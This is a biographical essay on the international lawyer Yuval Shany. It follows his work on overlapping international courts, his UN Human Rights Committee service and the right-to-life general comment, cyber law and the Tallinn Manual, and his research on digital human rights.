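# Yuval Shany: a professional biography, from international courts to AI and human rights

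## Legal education and research on international courts, 1995 to 2016

Yuval Shany is an Israeli international lawyer who holds the Hersch Lauterpacht Chair in Public International Law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (Steigman, 2026, *Facing Hard Truths*). His Hebrew University staff profile, *Yuval Shany*, also lists a senior research fellowship at the Israel Democracy Institute, visiting professorships in London and Geneva, and the leadership of a research group on digital human rights.

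Shany's field is international law, the rules that states accept in their dealings with one another and, since the Second World War, in their treatment of people. International human rights law consists of the treaties and other norms that set out what states owe to individuals. It binds private companies only indirectly, through the states that regulate them. A treaty binds the states that join it. A leading example is the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects rights such as life, liberty, privacy and free expression. Soft law consists of non-binding declarations, principles and guidelines that shape how lawyers read existing law and how governments write new treaties. In his doctoral thesis, *Competing Jurisdictions of International Courts and Tribunals*, Shany noted that international organisations create most soft law, through resolutions and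 standards.

International courts decide disputes about what a rule requires. Their judgments bind the parties, as those of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague bind the states that appear before it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which Shany later joined, has less authority. Its 18 independent experts monitor how states apply the ICCPR, question governments and consider complaints from individuals, but their conclusions do not bind a state as a judgment does. Lawyers call such a body "quasi-judicial" because it hears both sides and gives reasons much as a court would. In practice the difference in authority is smaller, because neither a court nor a committee has a police force and both rely on governments to act on their decisions.

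### Training and academic posts

Shany earned an LL.B. from the Hebrew University in 1995, an LL.M. in international legal studies from New York University in 1997 and a Ph.D. from the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS), University of London, in 2001. Philippe Sands, a barrister and scholar of international law, supervised the doctorate.

Before his thesis, according to the Hebrew University's 2023 *Curriculum Vitae*, Shany clerked at Israel's Ministry of Justice, worked briefly at a Jerusalem law firm and, in November 1998, appeared as counsel for Israel before the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, another of the UN's expert committees. An early article, written with Stephen Ostrowski for the *New York University Law Review*, dealt with the Chromalloy case, in which an American court enforced an arbitration award against Egypt that an Egyptian court had already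 annulled. The conflict between the two rulings was close to the problem he would take up in London.

From 1997 to 2005 Shany taught full time at the law school of the College of Management in Tel Aviv, and for part of that period he was also a visiting lecturer at the Hebrew University and Tel Aviv University. He also worked as a researcher for the Project on International Courts and Tribunals, and in 1999 he published a manual on those courts with Sands and Ruth Mackenzie. In 2005 the Hebrew University appointed him senior lecturer and gave him the Lauterpacht Chair. Its namesake, Hersch Lauterpacht (1897–1960), taught international law at Cambridge, sat as a judge of the ICJ and in 1945 published *An International Bill of the Rights of Man*, an early plan for protecting individuals through international law. Shany became a full professor in 2012 and was dean of the law faculty from that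 year until 2016.

### Several courts for one dispute

The thesis grew out of the spread of international courts in the 1990s. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with its own procedure for trade disputes, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea began work in Hamburg a year later. Governments that had long avoided accepting a court's jurisdiction in advance began to accept it more often. Nobody coordinated the new bodies. Within a country, a hierarchy of courts determines who hears a case, and a supreme court resolves contradictions. International law has no such hierarchy, so two or three tribunals can have jurisdiction over the same dispute, and none has to follow the others' rulings.

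Oxford University Press published a revised version of the thesis in 2003 as *The Competing Jurisdictions of International Courts and Tribunals*. Letelier, reviewing the book, picked out some of the overlaps Shany had mapped. The ICJ can hear any legal dispute between states that accept its jurisdiction, including disputes about the sea or trade that specialised tribunals also cover. A person whose government has violated their rights may be able to complain to either the UN Human Rights Committee or a regional court such as the European Court of Human Rights. A government that seizes a foreign company may face claims under investment law and human rights law at once.

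Overlap of this kind lets a claimant pick the most favourable court, a practice that lawyers call forum shopping. It can also force a defendant to fight the same case twice, and it can produce contradictory judgments with no court above to reconcile them. National legal systems have three traditional rules for these situations, and Shany examined whether international law contains them too:

- *Lis alibi pendens* ("a suit pending elsewhere"): a court declines or pauses a case while another court is hearing it.
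- *Res judicata* ("a matter judged"): once a court has given a final decision, the parties may not litigate the matter again.
- *Electa una via* ("one path chosen"): a party that has opted for one procedure loses access to the alternatives.

All three rules apply only if the two proceedings really compete, which Shany says requires essentially the same parties and the same issues, meaning the same facts and legal claims. Even closely related cases can fail this test. The American businessman Ronald Lauder and CME, a company he controlled, each pursued an arbitration against the Czech Republic over the same television station, under different investment treaties. In 2001 the tribunals ruled within ten days of each other. One refused Lauder compensation, while the other held the Czech Republic liable to CME, which eventually won about 270 million dollars plus interest. Because the claimants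 and treaties were formally different, a strict reading of the three rules would have stopped neither case. Shany returned to the two cases in a 2008 essay, "Similarity in the Eye of the Beholder", whose title refers to this difficulty.

Shany found that treaties deal with the choice of court in too many ways to yield a general principle. Article 292 of the European Community Treaty reserved disputes about Community law to the Community's own procedures. The North American Free Trade Agreement let a state choose between two trade procedures but held it to its choice. Other treaties left several procedures available in parallel. He found little practice on parallel cases but argued that *lis alibi pendens* might qualify as a general principle of law because most national systems recognise it. The evidence was strongest for *res judicata*, which international courts treat as binding.

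He turned to two looser doctrines to fill the gaps. The doctrine of abuse of rights requires anyone exercising a right, here the right to sue, to take account of those affected. Comity is the courtesy by which one court defers to another that is better placed to hear the case or received it first. Neither doctrine requires the parties and claims to match exactly, so both are more useful in cases like Lauder's, but also less predictable.

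Shany concluded that unregulated competition between international courts could undermine the coherence of international law. In his view, a legal system that contradicts itself loses standing, which makes states less willing to obey it. The thesis relied mainly on treaties and judgments, which cannot confirm this prediction about how governments behave. Shany granted that competition had good effects and did not want to abolish forum shopping, which he regarded as a legitimate right of claimants within limits. Some lawyers would leave the competition alone, because a choice of forums makes a claimant more likely to find a court with jurisdiction, rivalry may push courts to improve their procedures, and inconsistent rulings can expose a weak rule and help the law develop.

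The book's most ambitious remedies were a universal court of appeal, perhaps the ICJ, and a more limited power for the ICJ to rule on conflicts of jurisdiction. Shany thought states were unlikely to agree to either, since no major clash had yet alarmed them. He put more hope in smaller measures: clauses on overlapping jurisdiction in the treaties that create new courts, regular exchange of information between judges, and a habit of comity. The American Society of International Law gave him its certificate of merit for creative scholarship in 2004.

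### The MOX Plant dispute

While the book was in press, Ireland and the United Kingdom were in a dispute over the MOX plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea. The plant made nuclear fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive pollution of the sea and accused the United Kingdom of withholding information. The dispute involved three bodies of law: the OSPAR Convention, which protects the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic; the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea; and European Community law, since both countries were member states.

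In 2001 Ireland began an arbitration under the OSPAR Convention to obtain passages that the British government had removed from reports on the plant's economic case. Later that year it started a second arbitration under the law of the sea, about pollution and the duty to cooperate, and asked the Hamburg tribunal to stop the plant from opening in the meantime. In December 2001 the Hamburg judges refused, but ordered the two governments to exchange information. They also rejected a British objection that other procedures already covered the dispute, reasoning that similar duties in different treaties exist separately.

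*The MOX Plant and IJzeren Rijn Disputes* (2006) recounts that in the summer of 2003 the law-of-the-sea arbitrators suspended their proceedings and told the parties to first find out whether the European Court of Justice had jurisdiction. The OSPAR arbitrators, however, went ahead and issued their award in July. A majority rejected Ireland's request, interpreting the OSPAR Convention largely without reference to other law.

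In *The First MOX Plant Award*, Shany (2004) criticised the majority for treating the convention as a "self-contained" regime. He argued that the arbitrators recognised a narrower right to environmental information than other instruments do because they set aside the other environmental treaties and procedures that bore on the dispute. He also warned that their approach could deepen the fragmentation of international law. His objection therefore concerned how a tribunal interprets its own treaty as well as which tribunal should hear a case.

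The European Commission then took Ireland to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2006 that Ireland had broken Community law by going to outside arbitrators. Lavranos (2006) wrote that the judgment defended the court's position as the only and final judge of Community law between member states, but took away those states' freedom to choose where to settle disputes. The law-of-the-sea tribunal closed its case in 2008, and no court or tribunal had decided whether the plant violated the United Kingdom's obligations at sea. *The Epilogue in the MOX Plant Dispute* (2011) calls this outcome a waste of resources without justice.

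The traditional rules would not have prevented any of this, because Ireland's two arbitrations had the same parties but different legal claims, and the case in Luxembourg had different parties as well. The episode supports Shany's diagnosis better than his preferred remedy. One tribunal deferred, much as he recommended, and this helped leave the main question unanswered. The question also went unanswered because Ireland never brought the underlying claim to the European court.

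### Measuring whether international courts work

In 2008 Shany received a five-year grant from the European Research Council to study whether international courts do any good, a question that rules on overlap between courts leave open. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society that later elected him a member, describes these grants as awards for "pioneering research leaders". The project led to an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Courts* (2012), and a book of the same title with six co-authors (2014). Both draw on social science research on organisations and define an effective court as one that attains the goals its founders set for it.

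The analysis starts with the "mandate providers", Shany's name for the states and international organisations that create a court and define its task. Their expectations set the standard, regardless of what the litigants or judges hope for. Researchers can find these expectations hard to identify when a founding treaty is vague or its aims conflict. It also helps to separate ultimate goals from intermediate ones. For a war crimes court, lasting peace might be an ultimate goal and fair trials an intermediate step towards it.

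Shany attributes four generic goals to all international courts:

- to support the norms they apply, above all by getting states to comply with them;
- to settle disputes;
- to strengthen the wider institution or treaty regime to which they belong;
- to lend legitimacy to the exercise of public authority.

The weight of each goal varies from court to court, and most courts have further goals of their own. The researcher then compares the full list with the court's structure, procedures and results. Structure includes legal powers, independence and budget. Results matter most because they are the court's effects on the outside world, but they are the hardest to trace. For example, a government that stops mistreating prisoners after a judgment may have been responding to an election. The researcher can use structure and procedure as proxies for results, because a court without jurisdiction,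 money or independent judges is unlikely to achieve much. These proxies can mislead, since a court may leave wide powers unused, and its founders may never have wanted it to be very independent.

This framework explains Shany's doubts about judging courts by compliance, as many earlier studies did. A government will probably obey an order to pay a small sum, whereas an order to rebuild its prison system may bring only partial compliance after years, yet change far more. Ranking courts by compliance rates would therefore favor those that order only small changes. Shany's method still includes compliance as one result among several, and its weight depends on what the court's founders wanted.

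The book applies the method to five institutions: the ICJ, the WTO's dispute settlement system, the International Criminal Court, the European Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Justice. In the WTO chapter, Shany and Sivan Shlomo-Agon identified seven goals, including making world trade more predictable, preserving the balance of benefits between members and containing disputes over unilateral sanctions. They judged the system well equipped to meet these goals. It had compulsory jurisdiction and enough independence, members' compliance was satisfactory and unilateral sanctions had declined. However, they had concerns about its effects on developing countries and acknowledged that the available studies gave only a partial picture.

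The method's most contestable feature is how much authority it gives the founders. Some courts have become important by going beyond what their founders intended. In 1963, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on Community law in national courts, over the objections of several member states that took part in the case. Under a measure based on the founders' wishes, such a ruling may count as a failure or be missed altogether. There is also a practical difficulty, because founders often have several goals and do not rank them, and a researcher with seven overlapping goals has considerable freedom in choosing which results to emphasise.

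Shany offered the framework only as a basis for future research, to be worked out separately for each institution, and the book's case studies carry frequent caveats. These limits fairly answer the complaint about complexity, but they do less to address the problem of founders who disagree. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, stopped functioning because the United States, a founding member, had blocked the appointment of new judges, while most other members wanted the body to continue. Anyone using the framework to assess the WTO after that date has to decide which mandate providers' goals to measure it against.

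## Eight years on the UN Human Rights Committee, 2013 to 2020

Shany, who had been assessing international courts, joined the UN Human Rights Committee in January 2013. The committee, which meets in Geneva three times a year, works partly like a court. He served two four-year terms and kept his professorship in Jerusalem throughout.

### The Committee's work

Every state that has joined the ICCPR must report periodically on how it applies the treaty. Human rights organisations send in their own accounts, Committee members question a government delegation in public, and the Committee then publishes "concluding observations" with its criticisms and recommendations. The Committee's *Concluding observations on the fourth report of the United States of America* (2014), for example, followed two days of meetings with an American delegation.

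The Committee also decides complaints from individuals, but only against states that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. According to a Committee report from Shany's time there, 116 of the ICCPR's 169 parties had joined. The members first decide whether a complaint is admissible, which depends among other things on whether the person was under the state's jurisdiction and had tried the remedies available there. If it is, they decide whether the state violated the ICCPR and what it owes the victim, and they ask the government to report back within 180 days.

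The Committee can take years to decide a case, so it may ask a government to delay an irreversible step, such as an execution or a deportation, in the meantime. Such a request is called an interim measure. In 2015 and 2016 Shany was co-rapporteur for new communications (the UN's word for complaints) and interim measures. The post involves screening incoming cases and handling urgent requests between sessions. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 2951st meeting* (2013) records a warning in March 2013 from the newly elected chair, the British lawyer Nigel Rodley, that victims were waiting longer because the secretariat could not draft decisions fast enough.

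Finally, the Committee writes general comments, in which it states how it reads an article of the ICCPR. They are influential but not binding.

The Committee is easily confused with the UN Human Rights Council, a political body of 47 states whose delegates vote as their governments instruct. Moment's interview *Yuval Shany, First Israeli to Chair UN Human Rights Committee* (2018) opens by distinguishing the two but later calls the Committee the "UNHRC", an abbreviation more often used for the Council. The United States had left the Council a month earlier, accusing it of bias against Israel. Shany told the magazine that the Council was politicised and applied double standards, but that he generally preferred working to improve it from within.

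### Election and independence

Shany had first seen this kind of review from the government's side, when he represented Israel before the UN's committee on economic and social rights in 1998. He prepared and presented the country's first report to that committee, according to Israel's nomination papers in the United Nations' *Election of nine members of the Human Rights Committee* (2012). The papers also list him as a board member, from 2009 to 2012, of B'Tselem, an Israeli organisation that monitors human rights in the occupied territories and often criticises the government.

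In September 2012, Shany came seventh among fourteen candidates for nine seats on the Committee, with votes from 112 of the 164 states that took part, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights Elect Nine* (2012). The result ended a year-long diplomatic campaign, and the Israel Mission to the UN celebrated it as a major national achievement in *Israeli lawyer elected to UN Human Rights Committee*.

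That language fits awkwardly with the job, because members serve in a personal capacity, take no instructions from the state that nominated them and stay out of the Committee's review of that state. When he took his seat, Shany promised to act "impartially and conscientiously". But governments control nominations, so a member who wants another term needs the support of the government he is supposed to be independent of. At the 2012 election Liechtenstein, speaking also for Austria, Slovenia and Switzerland, asked for fairer campaigns in which candidates would present themselves to states and civil society on an equal footing.

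States re-elected Shany in 2016. Israel did not nominate him again in 2020, but CGLJ's *States Elect Nine Members to the UN Human Rights Committee* (2020) reports that four other countries also declined to renominate their sitting members that year, so the decision may not have been a judgment of his work.

### The chair and the 2018 interview

Shany became a vice-chair in 2017. On 2 July 2018 his colleagues elected him chair, after Yuji Iwasawa of Japan left to become a judge at the International Court of Justice. Shany was the first Israeli to hold the post. He served as chair until 2019 and then again as vice-chair until 2020. The chair runs the meetings and speaks for the Committee, but has one vote like every other member.

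In the interview with Moment that month, Shany said that political support for international human rights bodies had fallen, money was tighter and more states were failing to comply. He thought the main change since 2013 was a backlash against "political correctness" that let some governments openly take illiberal positions and challenge core principles of the human rights movement.

He also criticised his own country's policy towards the Palestinians. He said that it gave too little weight to the human rights consequences of 51 years of control over millions of foreigners, and that what it mostly lacked was "a sense of urgency" about resolving the situation. The interview shows that Shany was willing to contradict the government that had nominated him, two years before it would decide whether to nominate him again, though it cannot prove that he was impartial in closed deliberations.

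When asked about the Committee's purpose, Shany put government accountability first. He said the Committee also gave victims some measure of justice and acted as a professional "steering committee" that develops human rights law and adjusts it to new challenges. Many governments would accept the first two functions more readily than the third, as he had already found when drafting the Committee's general comment on the right to life.

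### General Comment No. 36

Article 6 of the ICCPR forbids states from taking life arbitrarily and restricts the death penalty. The Committee had explained it in two brief general comments, in 1982 and 1984. Rodley pressed for a replacement, and the work began with Shany and Rodley's *Draft general comment no. 36* (2015). After a public discussion in July 2015, the members went through the text paragraph by paragraph. Rodley died in January 2017, and Shany continued as sole rapporteur. The Committee finished its first reading that July, invited comments from states, organisations and individuals, and spent another year on a second reading.

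The Committee adopted the general comment in October 2018. Shany told his colleagues that it would have been better to finish in two years, but that the delay had produced a very thoroughly revised text (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Committee adopts General Comment*, 2018).

In *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee took the position that the right to life should not be interpreted narrowly. The right covers protection from unnatural or premature death and also the enjoyment of "a life with dignity". It therefore gives states duties well beyond restraint in the use of force. They should address general conditions that threaten life, including pollution, hunger, homelessness and epidemics, plan for disasters such as earthquakes and massive cyberattacks, and protect the environment against climate change. They must allow safe and legal abortion where a pregnancy endangers a woman's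 life or health, or would cause her substantial pain or suffering, such as after rape. Countries that have abolished the death penalty may never reintroduce it, and the others may use it only for intentional killing.

The Committee also applied the right to life to war. In its view, killing that complies with international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight, is "in general" not arbitrary. But a state that causes deaths by waging a war of aggression violates Article 6, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life. Shany and a fellow member, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, discussed these points with the American law professor Ryan Goodman in *Human Rights, Deprivation of Life and National Security*. The two members conceded that the Committee would have to "tread very carefully" before judging who had started a war, because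 neither its expertise nor its procedures suit that task.

Several governments thought the Committee had gone too far. Australia, Japan and the United States questioned the Committee's mandate, and states argued that its comments were non-binding opinions and guidelines, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee resumes discussion on draft General Comment* (2017). Some Committee members feared that other governments would copy these states. Shany summarised the complaints for his colleagues: the language was sweeping and often mandatory, the draft generalised from individual cases, it overlapped with the work of other UN committees, and it read too many other rights into Article 6. At a later meeting, he reported that some states saw new legal obligations in the paragraph on general living conditions, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee resumes discussing draft General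 Comment* (2018).

Shany replied that human rights depend on one another, and that the draft codified the Committee's existing practice while filling some gaps. The endnotes only partly support him. The passage on abortion relies on a 2016 decision against Ireland and several reviews of other states, but the one on climate change cites environmental treaties and declarations and no Committee decision. Such passages are examples of dynamic interpretation, which means reading an existing treaty to cover situations its drafters did not foresee. Some members openly defended this approach and called the ICCPR a "living document".

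Shany restated the Committee's long-standing position that a general comment is an authoritative interpretation of obligations that already bind states. A government that disagrees has no duty to obey the comment, but the Committee will apply that reading when it next examines the country. In 2010, the ICJ wrote that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations but was not obliged to follow them. Shany and Heyns told Goodman that the drafters had used "must" for binding standards and "should" for soft law, but that a text meant to last for decades had to make some judgments in grey areas. Shany later expressed doubts about how far expert interpretation can create rights.

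Opposition also came from outside government. Christophe Foltzenlogel, of a European legal group that campaigns against abortion, argues in his paper *General Comment on the Right to Life* that the Committee abandoned the unborn and contradicted the letter and spirit of the 1966 treaty. He also notes that the members adopted the text by consensus. Shany drafted, presented and defended the comment as rapporteur, but its positions belong to the Committee, and he had to write a text that eighteen members would accept.

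### Jurisdiction and Shany's own opinions

Members may attach individual opinions to decisions on complaints, and Shany's are better evidence of his own views. The most revealing one concerns how far the right to life extends beyond a state's borders.

In a 2004 general comment, the Committee had held that a state owes duties to anyone within its "power or effective control", even abroad. That test works for a prisoner on a foreign military base but less well for someone killed by a drone in a country the attacker does not control. Under General Comment No. 36, the test is therefore whether the state has power over a person's enjoyment of the right to life. This includes people abroad whose lives its activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Operationalising General Comment No. 36 and the Impact Model of Jurisdiction* (2021) calls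 this an "impact model". Shany had argued for a "functional approach" to the question in a 2013 article. He and Heyns defended the new wording to Goodman as a way to close gaps in protection without imposing unreasonable duties.

In November 2020, the Committee applied the wording to a 2013 shipwreck in the Mediterranean that had killed more than 200 people. The UN Human Rights Committee (2021) found that people on the sinking boat had called the rescue centre in Rome by 12.26 p.m. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue zone, and Malta accepted responsibility in writing at 2.35 p.m. An Italian navy ship was about an hour away, but Italy sent it only after 5 p.m., when the boat had already capsized. The majority held that the calls, the nearby ship and Italy's duties under the law of the sea had created a "special relationship of dependency", which placed the passengers under Italy's jurisdiction,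 and that Italy had violated their right to life.

Shany, Heyns and Photini Pazartzis of Greece dissented. They accepted that Italy may have made critical failures, but wrote that a state has jurisdiction only if it has actually brought people under its control, not if it merely could have, and that Malta had taken charge of the rescue. They warned that the majority's approach could upset the division of the sea into rescue zones, which exists to stop coastal states from leaving rescues to one another. They thought the approach might be suitable in areas for which no state was responsible.

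The dissent is hard to reconcile with the comment Shany had drafted, which expressly mentions people in distress at sea. The dissenters did not discuss the comment. The two may be consistent, because the comment ties the duty toward people in distress to states' existing rescue obligations, and Malta had the primary obligation here. The dissenters also objected to two states having jurisdiction over the same rescue, which recalls Shany's early work on overlapping courts.

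His other opinions show similar restraint. In a 2015 deportation case against Denmark, Shany, Iwasawa and Vardzelashvili, in their *Individual opinion of Committee members*, invoked the Committee's rule that national authorities should normally assess the facts unless their assessment is arbitrary or amounts to a denial of justice. Three years later Shany relied on the same rule in another Danish case, in a *Joint opinion* with Brands-Kehris, Cleveland and colleagues. These are only a handful of cases out of hundreds, but they suggest that he was readier to state broad duties in a general comment than to find that a particular government had broken them.

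### Autonomous weapons and privacy

Under paragraph 65 of General Comment No. 36, states that develop, buy or use any weapon "must always consider their impact on the right to life". A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. The Committee based a similar duty on human rights law, which also applies in peacetime and to policing.

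The Committee gave the example of autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It wrote that systems "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise "difficult legal and ethical questions", including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that such systems "should not be developed and put into operation", in peace or war, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other applicable international law.

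This is a condition rather than a ban, and it puts the burden on whoever wants to field the weapon. It leaves open who must be satisfied, by what test, and whether a state may build a system to find out if it can meet the condition. According to Heyns and Shany's account of the drafting, the word "should" marks the conclusion as softer than the duty to consider a weapon's impact.

The Committee had no cases of its own to cite, so its endnote refers to a 2013 report that Heyns wrote as a UN investigator of unlawful killings, before he joined the Committee. Heyns had called on states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they agreed on rules, but the Committee settled on a milder position. Shany gave his own view in a later article on autonomous weapons and the right to life.

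On the day it adopted the comment, the Committee discussed what to write about next. The candidates included the right to privacy, but some members said the Committee had too few decisions on the subject and knew too little about the technology. It provisionally chose peaceful assembly instead.

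## The Israel Democracy Institute and the move to digital rights, 2008 to 2024

In 2018, some members of the UN Human Rights Committee said they knew too little about technology to write on privacy. Shany was already studying the subject in Jerusalem, at the Hebrew University and the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), an independent research institute that proposes reforms to Israeli law and government. He became a senior research fellow at the IDI in 2008 and later its vice president for research. The Hebrew University dates the vice presidency to 2017–2021, while the IDI's *Prof. Yuval Shany* gives 2018–2022. By either set of dates, he was vice president while he chaired the Committee.

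### Constitutional reform and online hate speech

Shany's early work for the institute was about security. In 2009 he wrote a study of proportionality, the principle that a state must not cause more harm than its purpose justifies. In 2011 he and Amichai Cohen published recommendations on how Israel should investigate allegations of war crimes.

He also worked on constitutional law. Israel has no single constitutional document, but its parliament, the Knesset, passes Basic Laws, which the Supreme Court treats as superior to ordinary statutes. In 2018 the Knesset adopted the Nation State law, a Basic Law that reserves the right to national self-determination in Israel to the Jewish people. Critics objected that the law did not mention equality, which no other Basic Law expressly guaranteed either. In 2020 the IDI published Shany's proposal for a Basic Law on equality. He and Yedidia Stern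 also edited a commentary on the Nation State law, and Shany wrote its chapter on self-determination.

The institute's work on hate speech shifted Shany's focus from governments to companies. With Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, the IDI convened an international team for a yearlong study. Shany's *Recommendations for Reducing Online Hate Speech* describes workshops in Jerusalem, Geneva and Irvine, California, and three research papers. The team's sixteen recommendations appeared with the papers in *Reducing Online Hate Speech*, a 2020 IDI volume edited by Shany.

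The recommendations were meant as a basis for platforms' own policies. *Hate Speech On Social Media*, by Abend, Shwartz Altshuler and Shany, summarises a model for such a policy from the institute's research. A platform would assess a post against six criteria, each with its own scale of severity, and then follow a detailed procedure for applying its rules. The criteria rely on definitions that most countries and most major platforms already accept. Each company would still choose its own policy, but would have to state it explicitly instead of leaving moderators to improvise.

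A document on online hate speech on the Knesset's website includes the recommendations as an appendix, so they reached Israeli politics as well as the companies. They had no legal force, however, and a platform that tightens its rules voluntarily can loosen them again, as Meta did in January 2025 when it relaxed its rules on hateful content on Facebook and Instagram. Shany's later research on digital rights returned to the problem of private companies' power over speech.

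### Cyber operations and the Tallinn Manual

In 2016 Israel's National Cyber Directorate, the government agency for civilian cyber defence, gave a three-year grant for a cyber law programme at the Hebrew University. Shany coordinated the programme from that year and became its director in 2017, according to the university's *Prof. Yuval Shany*. He commented on government plans despite the government funding, and the university's list of his blog posts includes "Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things", about a national cybersecurity bill.

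More grants followed. The Dutch foreign ministry funded research on the attribution of cyber-attacks (2018–2020), and Israeli insurers paid for work on smart cars (2018–2021). A Volkswagen Foundation project on robot behaviour began in 2020, as did a joint project with the University of Geneva on liability for autonomous vehicles. A 2021 grant covered "level 3" cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over. Such cars raise the question of how far the law can hold people responsible for supervising machines that react faster than they do. Shany later faced the same question about weapons.

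The programme's best-known early product was a study of the *Tallinn Manual*. No general treaty governs cyber operations, so a group of experts invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia set out how existing international law applies to them. The first edition (2013) dealt with cyber warfare. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) added the far more common operations that fall short of war. One of its rules classifies a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical one. Another requires a state to take all feasible measures to stop operations from its territory that seriously harm other states' rights.

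The experts presented these rules as existing law, but only states can make international law. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. In 2018 Shany and Dan Efrony, a former chief legal officer of the Israeli military, published a study of whether states were treating the rules this way. They examined what governments did in eleven cyber operations after the first *Manual*, and whether they justified it in legal terms.

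In one case, the United States blamed hackers linked to Iran for flooding the websites of American banks with traffic and for breaking into the control system of a small dam near New York. It asked other governments to help stop the attacks on the banks, and in 2016 prosecutors charged seven Iranians under American criminal law. The attorney general promised not to let any "individual, group, or nation" sabotage American financial institutions. But charging individuals does not require a government to say which rule of international law another state has broken.

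Efrony and Shany used the term "optionality" for one such pattern, in which states invoke international law on cyber operations only when it suits them. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the *Manual*'s rules and that governments differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They also thought that a growing need for joint responses to attacks might make the rules more attractive, since allies who act together need to agree on what the attacker did wrong.

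Eleven publicised incidents are a small sample of a largely secret activity. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a government that does not cite a rule may reject it or may not want to reveal its evidence. But open disagreement supported the study's caution. Under the *Manual*, a cyber operation can be unlawful because it violates another state's sovereignty, but in May 2018 the British attorney general said he was not persuaded that any such specific rule existed. More governments have since published national positions on how international law applies to cyber operations, a practice the Council of Europe describes as so far specific to this field. These statements fill part of the gap that Efrony and Shany found, though they do not show how a government will act under attack.

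Shany next worked with Michael Schmitt, who had edited the *Manual*, on a 2020 article about an international mechanism for establishing who carried out hostile cyber operations. Even an agreed rule is of little use to the victim without a credible finding of who was behind the operation.

### Three generations of digital human rights

States had been quicker to agree on a principle for human rights online. In 2012 the UN Human Rights Council affirmed that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online", and the Council and the General Assembly repeated the idea in later resolutions. The principle has the advantage of denying governments the excuse that human rights law does not apply to the internet, without requiring them to negotiate a new treaty.

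Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky, a researcher at the Hebrew University, and Shany questioned whether it is enough to treat the rules for offline and online settings as equivalent, a formula they call "normative equivalency." They presented their argument at a seminar in June 2020 and published it the following year (Dror-Shpoliansky and Shany, *It's the End of the (Offline) World as We Know It*, 2021).

In *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, Shany (2023) restates the case against relying only on the formula that offline rights also apply online. An old right may need so much alteration to work online that only its name survives. In other cases, users have needs that no offline right covers. Governments and companies may also take the formula as reassurance that they can carry on as before. Shany also warns that if lawyers declare the old rights unsuitable before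 states have agreed on new ones, users may end up with neither.

The 2021 article sorts the responses to this problem into three "generations". The term comes from the Czech-French jurist Karel Vasak, who in the 1970s divided human rights into civil liberties, welfare rights and rights of solidarity between peoples.

First-generation digital rights are existing rights that lawyers reinterpret for online life. Privacy, for example, once mainly protected the home and other intimate spaces from intrusion. Data protection law extended it to personal information, and large-scale data analysis has extended it again, to public information from which someone can infer private facts. Its justification has also shifted, from being left alone to controlling one's data and being free from manipulation. Freedom of expression has also changed. Human rights bodies traditionally distrusted government regulation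 of speech because they assumed that information was scarce and more of it was better. Shany argues that online information is excessive and harmful material can crowd out the useful, which strengthens the case for regulation. The hate speech project also relies on this reasoning. One objection is that governments can use the same argument to silence critics.

Second-generation rights are new rights without a close offline parallel, such as the right not to be subject to automated decisions in important matters. The European Union's data protection regulation already contains a version of this right. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied it to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. Shany's later AI bill of human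 rights also proposes new rights.

The third generation changes who has rights and who has duties. A large platform's rules and software can affect a user's freedom of speech more than any statute, so third-generation proposals would give platform companies human rights duties of their own. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, gives "virtual persons" as an example of possible new rights-holders.

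The categories in Shany's typology overlap. He lists internet access both as part of the existing freedom of expression and as a possible new right, and the typology cannot settle which it is. If access is part of free expression, every party to the ICCPR already has to respect it, whereas an independent right needs states to recognise it first.

Shany adds that digital life is straining three features of human rights law: the tying of a state's duties mainly to its own territory, the focus on governments, and the application of each treaty in isolation. Almost twenty years earlier, he had criticized the arbitrators in the MOX Plant case for applying a treaty in isolation.

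Other scholars see less need for new rights. Kettemann and Böck (2024), in *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, argue that existing rights should be "applied and strengthened, rather than questioned". One advantage of this approach is that states have already accepted these rights, and renegotiating them could leave people with weaker protection. It is less convincing where the main problem is a private company's power, because existing treaties, however firmly applied, affect the company only through a state willing to regulate it.

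### The European Research Council project

In 2023 Shany received his second five-year grant from the European Research Council, to run until 2028. The project takes its name, Three Generations of Digital Human Rights, from the typology. It also covers protections outside human rights law, such as platforms' community standards and "rights by design", the practice of building safeguards into a product. The plan in CORDIS combines a history of digital rights, an analysis of gaps and conflicts between them, a comparison with earlier changes in human rights law, interviews with people involved, and an evaluation based on theories of rights and corporate responsibility.

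The Three Generations of Digital Human Rights team lists thirteen journal articles from 2023 to 2026 in its *Publications*. Their subjects include the legality of internet shutdowns, Facebook's moderation of Ethiopian languages and the exclusion of people whose languages AI models handle badly. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, a member of the team, also published a "Third-World critique" of human rights standards for content moderation, standards that Shany relied on in his own work on hate speech. The team has sent expert submissions to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and to the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

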